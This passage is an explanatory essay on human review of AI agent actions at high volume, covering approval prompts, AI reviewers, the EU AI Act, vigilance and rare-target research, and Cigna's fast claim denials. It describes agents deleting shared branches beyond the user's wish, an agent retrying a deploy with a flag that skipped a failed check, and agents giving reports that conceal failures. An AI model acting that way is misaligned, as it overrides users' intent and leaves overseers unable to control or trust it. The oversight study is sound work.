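# Human review of AI agent actions at high volume, and what can replace it

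## What human review of agent actions is and when it is meaningful

Human review of AI agent actions means having a person check what an AI system does during a task, with the authority to stop it, correct it or undo the result. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. It takes the next step itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and the reader decides what to do with it.

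The idea of a "human in the loop" is older than AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation the human is there to prevent accidents, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning to give feedback that developers use for further training. The person who supervises an agent takes on all three roles, and is usually also the user who wants the task done.

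An action is a step an agent takes that affects something outside itself, such as a command, a file change or a payment. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. Text that proposes deleting a file is output, and the file still exists. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors, and that testing before release cannot cover them either, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of steps a flexible system might take. Agents therefore also need supervision while they are running.

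### One request and the points where a person can step in

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a small case that shows most of the difficulties. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on code. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines (local branches) and others on a server they share with colleagues (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches.

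Listing the branches changed nothing, so the delete command was the action that mattered. Anthropic gives three reasons for blocking it: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The company adapted the case from an internal log of agent misbehaviour and classes it as overeagerness, in which an agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. An ordinary permission system might not block the deletion, because a programmer's account often has the right to delete branches, and an agent working through that account has the same right. That right does not establish that this user wanted these branches deleted. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from action control, which also governs what the system may do with its tools at the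 moment it acts.

A person could have intervened at five points.

The earliest point is before the work starts, when a person can set limits. Someone could configure the server so that the agent's account cannot delete anything on it. This is a fixed check, which applies set rules and gives the same result each time; tests and proof checkers are other examples. A sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach, works in a similar way. The person decides on the limits once and they then apply automatically, though they need some upkeep. Anthropic notes that every new capability has to be configured in a sandbox, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

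Next, the user can ask for a plan and agree to it. This user would have had a chance to object if the plan had mentioned the remote server, but not if its only description was "remove stale branches". Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

The third point is the action itself. An approval prompt is a request that stops the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. Claude Code by default shows one before it runs a command or modifies a file, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of them. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well deserve approval. Judging that would require a count of the harmful requests among them. An AI reviewer can also decide instead of the person. It is a separate AI model, or a separate run of the same model, that allows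 or blocks an agent's actions. It may pass some cases back to a person, which is called escalation. In Anthropic's version, the agent stops and the user takes over after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. Here, that person would have had to notice that the list on the screen came from the shared server and stop the agent before the next command ran.

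The last point at which a person can review an action is after the agent has taken it. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check on each edit, and points out that users can review those edits through version control. Version control keeps the earlier versions, so reviewing the edits late does little harm. But if an agent deletes something on a shared server, a later reviewer can only discover the loss, so a person needs to step in before the deletion.

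### What the reviewer is there for

Organisations often add a reviewer without deciding what the reviewer should contribute. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise policymakers for the same omission, because nobody can assess whether adding a human improved anything without knowing what the human was for. They list nine roles and observe that one person often fills several at once. For agent actions, three purposes matter most.

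One purpose of human review is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues include correcting factual mistakes under this purpose, and a "resilience" role also fits, in which the person takes over or shuts the system down when it malfunctions. Their cautionary example is MIDAS, a system Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations it made with no human involved were wrong, as were 44% of those a human had reviewed. A process can therefore be wrong very often even with human review. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between the error rates is not a clean measure of what the reviewers added.

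A second purpose of review is to make judgements that no rule settles. One form is what Crootof and colleagues call situational correction, in which a person corrects an answer that is sound in general but wrong in the particular case. Their example is a medical risk calculator that assumes blood transfusions are available, applied to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Similarly, a branch that nobody has touched for a year fits any sensible definition of old, but a colleague may be keeping it for a customer who still runs an earlier release. An age threshold can't reveal that, so somebody has to know it or ask. This purpose also includes correcting bias when a result is statistically accurate but conflicts with social values, and giving reasons to the people affected. It also includes what the article calls a dignitary role, which rests on the view that people facing a serious decision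 are owed a human decision-maker. These last two roles hardly arise with branches, but they do when an agent rejects job applicants.

The third purpose is accountability: being the one who must explain a decision and bear its consequences. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human might legitimately carry this if the human has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang have called a "liability sponge", who soaks up blame for a result that others shaped. One of the article's examples is the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship had a new navigation system, and its notice of which station had control of the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody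 responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. (How the law divides liability when no person reviewed an action at all is a further problem.)

The four remaining roles on the list are to slow a process down, link it to its users, preserve a job, and serve as proof that somebody did something about the risk. Every approval prompt slows the process somewhat, because the action waits while the user reads. The last role, the "stand-in", is more questionable. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently fill it, and an organisation chart does not distinguish them from people who catch errors.

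Keeping the purposes of review separate is useful because different things can serve them. A fixed check on the server would have caught the branch deletion every time, but it can't give an explanation to the colleague who lost a month of work. A manager who signs off the agent's log at the end of each month can give that explanation, but the sign-off comes too late to prevent the deletion.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

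A reviewer may have a clear purpose and still be unable to achieve it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person's oversight, when it aims to reduce risk, is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person can lack any one of these and still have the other three.

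Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Watching is not enough, and neither are what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Suppose the user in the branch case understands the command, is wide awake, wants to protect the shared server and clicks "refuse". The refusal does nothing if the tool had already sent the command when the prompt appeared, or if the agent responds by deleting the same branches through another route. Something similar happened in another incident on Anthropic's list, where an agent's deploy command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check. An option to override that lasts a fraction of a second also gives a person hardly any power.

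Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose. For the branch deletion, the user would need to know that the branches are on the shared server, which names the pattern matches, and have some idea of who else uses them. A prompt that shows only the command and its pattern leaves most of this out, so a user who means well and is able to refuse still cannot tell a harmless deletion from a harmful one. The agent's own explanation is a weak substitute. Anthropic describes honest mistakes in which an agent wrongly believes a branch is its own, and its explanation would then repeat the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures.

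Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through with it, which includes being able to stay focused on the task. Sterz and colleagues treat it as largely a matter of circumstances. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, the oversight fails however conscientious the person is. On their account, even someone who reflexively slams a stop button within milliseconds to save a factory worker has made a real decision. In the branch case, suppose the prompt lists every branch with its owner and refusing would work, but the user has just approved sixty routine requests and clicks before reading. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and to miss what it does not flag, adds to the problem. Sterz and colleagues note that this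 bias is especially likely when the system is usually right, because it is then rational to focus on other things.

A reviewer has fitting intentions when they intend what the role calls for, which is to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others. A malicious reviewer lacks these intentions, but a conflict of roles is a more common problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both invite the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. A user who approves an agent's actions has a similar conflict, because they want the branches deleted by lunchtime but also have to consider whether colleagues still need them. The user may understand the risk and take it anyway. Organisations can unintentionally make this worse. If reviewers must write a report to override an action but not to approve one, some will approve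 actions they have doubts about.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, and that oversight is effective when the overseer has both this responsibility and fitting intentions. On this account, a reviewer who had no power over the deletion, or could not have known what it would destroy, is not morally responsible for it, whatever the approval log records. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that found a similar pattern in people's own perceptions. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one.

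The framework is a conceptual argument, and its creators say considerable empirical research is needed to work out which practical measures support which condition. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The framework also assumes the goal is to reduce risk, so it is less useful to someone who wants a human involved for the sake of dignity. A reviewer who satisfies all four conditions reasonably well can still be wrong. The conditions describe whether a person is in a position to do the job, so the number of harmful actions the person stops still has to be measured.

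*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, ties the same conditions to the design of the reviewer's job. For example, it links attention to a stimulating task. It also links causal power to reviewers identifying with the role and seeing their contribution as meaningful, but reviewers can feel that way even when their decisions have no effect.

### What the law requires

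The most detailed legal standard is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

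- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

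Sterz and colleagues compared this list with their conditions, using the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024. The items on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access, and those on overriding and stopping correspond to causal power and self-control. Article 26(2), which applies to organisations that use the systems, adds competence, training, authority and support. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent. The item on automation bias looks like the weakest of the five. It requires that reviewers can remain aware of the bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. A warning on the sixty-first approval prompt would arguably raise the reviewer's awareness without changing anything else. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) criticises UK and EU law more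 broadly for concentrating on certain human-machine arrangements that may not achieve the intended results, and argues that failures are often outside the human's control.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union postponed it through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. For most systems already on the market by then, the duty arises only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

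The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses. An agent that screens job applications would normally count as an employment use. A coding agent that tidies branches would not normally fall under Annex III, so the Act mostly sets no legal minimum for its review.

Data protection law already applies, though to a narrower set of actions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on individuals. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can generally demand human intervention. Crootof and colleagues trace the restriction to the worry that a purely automated decision undermines a person's dignity by reducing them to their data. On that reasoning, a human may be needed even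 when the machine is more accurate.

An organisation cannot escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data protection regulators, said in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review carried out after the decision. The objection has some force, because authority, competence and data describe the reviewer's position, as the first two Sterz conditions do, and a reviewer can have all of them and still approve each case in two seconds.

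### Questions to put to any review

- What is the reviewer there to do: catch errors, make a judgement that no rule settles, answer for the result, or some mixture?
- Does the reviewer see the action before it takes effect? If not, can anyone still undo it?
- When the reviewer refuses, does the action stop, and can the agent reach the same result by another route?
- Apart from the agent's own description, what does the reviewer see of what the action will affect and whom?
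- How many actions has the same person already reviewed today, and how long does each one get?
- What does a refusal cost the reviewer in time, paperwork or unfinished work?
- If an approved action does harm, who has to explain it, and did that person have the power and the information to prevent it?
- Has anyone measured how many harmful actions the reviewer stops?

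## How a large volume of actions changes what reviewers catch

How many harmful actions a reviewer stops depends partly on how many requests the reviewer has to read. An organisation can estimate that load before it gives anyone the job:

reviewers needed = requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60 ÷ share of working time spent reviewing

Dividing by 60 gives the hours of reading that arrive each hour. The last division allows for the time reviewers spend on other things, such as taking breaks and following up on refusals.

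*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex took 9,280 of them in a sandbox, where it needs no approval. The other 720, or 7.2%, reached outside the sandbox, and in manual mode each would have stopped the agent until somebody answered. Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions an hour in these proportions and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request. The requests would then take 720 × 0.5 = 360 minutes, or six hours of reviewing for every hour of agent activity. If reviewers spend 70% of their time reviewing, the organisation needs 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6 people, so nine. Without the sandbox, reviewers would have to read all 10,000 actions, which would take about 120 people.

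Thirty seconds is often too little time to review a request. For the branch deletion described earlier, the reviewer might have to ask a colleague whether the branches are still in use, and the answer can take many minutes. A reviewer who covers several agents must also recall what each one is working on to understand its requests. At two minutes per request, the example requires 35 people, and at five minutes it requires 86.

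The work is also less even than an average suggests. Suppose that 95% of the 720 requests are routine and take five seconds each, while the remaining 36 take ten minutes each. The total is just under seven hours, six of them spent on the 36 difficult requests. Ten people could manage this if they knew which requests need ten minutes, but they mostly find out by reading, and a destructive command can look much like the harmless one before it.

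Few organisations will hire 35 people to approve commands. It is easier to keep their existing staff and let them spend less time on each request. One person who spends 70% of an hour on 720 requests has 3.5 seconds for each, even if nobody has decided that this is enough. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way these systems fail. According to Trębacz and colleagues, some individual users respond to the load by turning the restrictions off, some by allowing whole classes of commands in advance, and some by approving commands they do not fully understand.

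### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people catch dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

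The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the AI reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the AI reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
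|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the AI reviewer could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the AI reviewer alone. Testers caught a smaller share of the commands that the AI reviewer missed (6 of 116, about 5%) than of those it caught (137 of 937, about 15%). One explanation is that some commands looked less dangerous than others to both.

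People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as the session went on, about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. In the example above, each of the nine reviewers reads 80 requests an hour and so reaches the fiftieth in under 40 minutes. The drop may have more than one cause, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been careless from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random, or how many testers were in the late group.

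With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the overall figure of 13.6% is about two percentage points either way, so chance is not a serious problem. It is less clear whether people behave like this at work. The testers could not destroy anything they cared about, and they did not know the project as a developer knows their own, which probably lowered the catch rate. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting old branches looks reasonable until someone checks where the branches are. Both of these probably raised the rate.

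Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. That interest is more of a concern for the comparison between the AI reviewer and the human testers than for the human figure alone. If the dangerous commands resembled the ones Anthropic built its AI reviewer to block, the 89% catch rate overstates how well that reviewer would do on other commands, but the testers still approved 910 of the dangerous commands. The published results also omit how often the AI reviewer or the testers stopped harmless commands. The catch rate needs to be read alongside that false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches 100% of dangerous commands.

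Some evidence from real projects points the same way as the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

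Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with its results, because a person who expects one important change and sets aside twenty minutes to review it is in a very different position from the testers.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, compared with the 93% it reported in March 2026. The company sees this high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. Neither rate alone can establish this, as a small calculation shows.

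Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses all 5, along with 25 harmless ones that look doubtful. A second reviewer refuses 30 requests at random without reading any. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of 3% on average. A reviewer can have both a high approval rate and a high catch rate. OpenAI's AI reviewer, for example, approves around 99% of the requests it receives, and Trębacz and colleagues found that it denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

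Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to say no, and the difference suggests that they engage more with plans than with single commands. A rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous, since users also reject plans because they prefer another design or have changed their minds. The comparison does not show how many harmful commands users approve.

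### Attention declines within half an hour

Researchers have studied lapses like the testers' since the Second World War. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, describes how the work began. British airborne radar observers spent many hours watching a screen for small blips that could indicate German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more signals as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

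Mackworth built a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps. Subjects had to report when it occasionally made a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Later studies found the same decline in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

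The finding most relevant to high volumes is that people detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when the harmless events around those signals come faster. This happens even when the share of events that are signals stays constant, so the faster pace itself reduces detection. People also perform worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they cannot rest between them. Requests from a group of agents are likely to be both fast and irregular. The complexity of the task has had less consistent effects. In one experiment, people's performance declined from the first signal when they monitored three displays at once. In several others, people who watched as many as 36 sources for hours showed little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout.

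*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research and finds that psychologists still disagree about what declines. The observer may become worse at telling signals from other events (a loss of sensitivity) or may demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). The observer may also stop paying attention for a while, by looking away or thinking about something else. This third possibility is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data, because an observer who isn't paying attention makes no reports, correct or mistaken.

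Mackworth's attempts to prevent the decline are easier to apply. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Telling reviewers to stay alert or reminding them about automation bias is therefore unlikely to help much on its own.

An observer who daydreams at a radar screen misses the signal by doing nothing, so Mackworth's results apply most directly to someone who watches an agent work and is supposed to interrupt it. Approval prompts are different because the agent stays stopped until someone approves. Inattention then does harm only if the person still clicks "approve", and research on rare targets better explains why people do that.

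### Harmful actions are rare, and people miss rare things

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target was present. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, even though the targets were no harder to see.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity from the criterion, shows how this can happen. It treats every item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence of danger. Harmful items give more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer refuses whatever exceeds a threshold. With z standing for the conversion of a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, the two quantities are:

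sensitivity d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 catches 84% of harmful items and stops 16% of harmless ones. If the criterion rises to 1, the reviewer can still distinguish harmful items from harmless ones just as well, but false alarms drop to about 2% and the catch rate drops to 50%.

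The theory also gives the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors, where p is the share of items that are harmful:

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[ (1 − p) ÷ p × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss ]

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and 1% of the items are harmful, the best criterion for this reviewer is about 2.3, at which they catch only about 10% of the harmful items. A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible should therefore let nearly everything through. The best criterion returns to 0 only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For the organisation, a deleted database may well be thousands of times worse than a short delay. The consequences for the reviewer can be quite different, because the delay affects them at once and the loss may affect somebody else next month. Some of what looks like carelessness may therefore be a sensible response to incentives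 that don't match the organisation's interests.

Experiments largely support this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of trials contained a target with one in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer that nothing was there. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, while sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a target was present, did not change significantly. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

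Reviewers miss some problems because they act too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that observers can become so used to pressing the "nothing there" key that they press it before they have finished looking. A user whose last sixty answers were "approve" has had similar practice. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of the trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. Both explanations can be true, since a person whose mind has wandered can keep pressing a key.

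Mammography specialists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare, despite their expertise and having more to lose than the testers or other people in laboratory studies. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe had specialists read the same set of images under two conditions. HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30% of the cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. Caruso and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The specialists still caught 70% of the cancers in the clinic, so their results do not suggest that professionals in general miss 86% of what matters, as the testers did. But some professionals have done far worse than the specialists, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search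 performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for airport baggage screeners.

Harmful actions by agents may be rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. Most of those that Caruso and colleagues collected used rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 80 an hour meets a harmful one about every 12.5 working hours. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, that reviewer stops one about every 92 working hours, or less than once in two working weeks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with rarer targets, in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items from the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the thirty kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had also had less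 practice at recognising the rarest kinds, which may explain part of the difference.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that raised detection was a series of short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Feedback can also make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people learn to expect nothing. Feedback helped in Mackworth's experiments, so its effect seems to depend on the task and on what people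 learn from it.

All these studies tested people on looking for an object in a picture or on a display. Reading a command and working out its consequences is a different skill, so their percentages should not be applied to it. Anthropic's experiment is closer to the real task, but it does not separate the effects of tiredness and rarity. A tester who met the dangerous command after 50 prompts had been working for some time and had also seen 50 requests without a planted danger, so the fall from 17% to 5% cannot be attributed to either one alone.

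### Trusting the system and losing the skill to check it

People also miss errors because they have come to trust the system that makes them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides errors from automation bias into omissions and commissions. A user who never looks at the log because no prompt has appeared risks an error of omission, while one who approves a harmful deletion of branches because the agent described them as stale makes an error of commission.

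The first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, shows how far such trust can go. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Even people who understand the technology can trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues report that shortly before the crash, Tesla's own president had tested the system and admitted to missing motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. American regulators later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling two million vehicles and updating the software to make alerts more prominent, and the regulator opened a new investigation the following April. These cases show that an alert can fail to bring back a person's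 attention, but they are not experiments, so they do not show how often the bias causes an error.

Unlike tiredness, this kind of trust grows with the system's good record. Better agents could therefore lower the catch rate in two ways, by earning more trust and by making harmful actions rarer. Harm could still fall. Suppose agents used to propose 10 harmful actions per 1,000 and reviewers caught 40% of them, so 6 got through. If better agents propose only 1 per 1,000 and reviewers catch 20%, 0.8 gets through. The organisation is safer, but reviewers spend the same hours reading and now stop 0.2 harmful actions per 1,000 requests instead of 4.

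What reviewers are able to recognise also changes, though more slowly. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over needs more skill than routine operation because the situation is unusual, but an operator who only monitors gets little practice, and skill decays without use. Bainbridge also pointed out that the people monitoring systems at the time were former manual operators who still relied on what they had learned before automation, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

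Bainbridge's argument about lost skill also applies to software. A programmer who has written deletion scripts for ten years may notice that a pattern matches too much, while someone who has only approved such scripts has had fewer chances to learn what goes wrong. Shorter shifts would not help, because rest does not give reviewers a skill they have lost or never learned. Bainbridge argued from industrial practice and gave no measured rate of decline, and it remains uncertain how quickly people who review agents lose the ability to judge what they approve.

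### Reviews of 1.2 seconds at an insurer

When an organisation needs professionals to decide a very large number of cases, the time they spend on each can become very short. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna turned claims down without looking at patients' records. A former Cigna doctor said of the routine, "We literally click and submit." According to documents cited in the article, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each case.

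The error here is a wrongful refusal, whereas the danger with agents is usually a wrongful approval. In both cases, the person's answer barely changes the outcome. Patients who sued Cigna allege that its policies promised a decision by a medical director, but that the medical directors were not really involved. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna calls the original report "misleading and inflammatory" and argues that the lawsuits misunderstand how its PxDx process works and when the company uses it.

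The allegations about PxDx remain unproved. The California case is currently scheduled for trial on 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. In the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in the California case on 24 August, both sides said they had mostly finished exchanging documents, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of a wider class of patients. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments on that question by 29 October 2026 and their final reply by 15 March 2027.

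A former Cigna doctor's account suggests what a slower review can find. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...*, report that Debby Day, who worked there for nearly 15 years, found the wrong name, body part or disease in files that Cigna's nurses had prepared. In one, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day's correction almost certainly prevented a denial. Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on their decisions. Day said her managers did not want to hear about the mistakes. They put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

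## What responsibility, reputation and judgement add to a review

The case for human review relies on people like Debby Day, who kept correcting files at Cigna despite pressure to work faster. The argument is that a person who could lose a job, a licence or a good name by being wrong reviews better than a filter, which has nothing to lose.

Responsibility, reputation and judgement could each improve a review in a different way. People who face consequences for their decisions may put in more effort and check actions they would otherwise simply approve. A record of past decisions may help an organisation choose reviewers, because it shows whose approvals have been reliable. A person can also judge the task as a whole, including whether it was a good idea in the first place.

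Consequences cannot make an automatic checker more careful, but this matters less than it would for a human reviewer because the checker's performance is less likely to decline over many reviews. A permission rule treats the ten-thousandth command the same way as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer's catch rate held steady while the human testers' rate fell from 17% to 5%. The people who build and configure the checker still need a reason to do that work well.

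An automated checker can have something like a reputation if an organisation measures its error rates. Testing it on 100 known harmful commands takes minutes. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a person who reads 80 requests an hour needs 1,250 hours to see 100 harmful ones, and nobody may ever find out which of those the person missed. The checker's measured rate applies only to the version tested and to actions like those in the test, so it is of little use once a developer replaces the underlying AI model.

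Judgement is harder to imitate. An AI reviewer can criticise a plan if asked, but it has only the information in its input. Its job is also usually to decide whether an action is allowed, which is a narrower question than whether anyone should want it.

### Being accountable makes some people check more

Much of the evidence on effort comes from aviation research. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a flight simulation. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid stayed silent at six of the 100 events, and students who relied on it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 among students who had no aid. It also gave six wrong directives, of which the students followed 3.92 on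 average. (The aid still improved performance overall, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89.)

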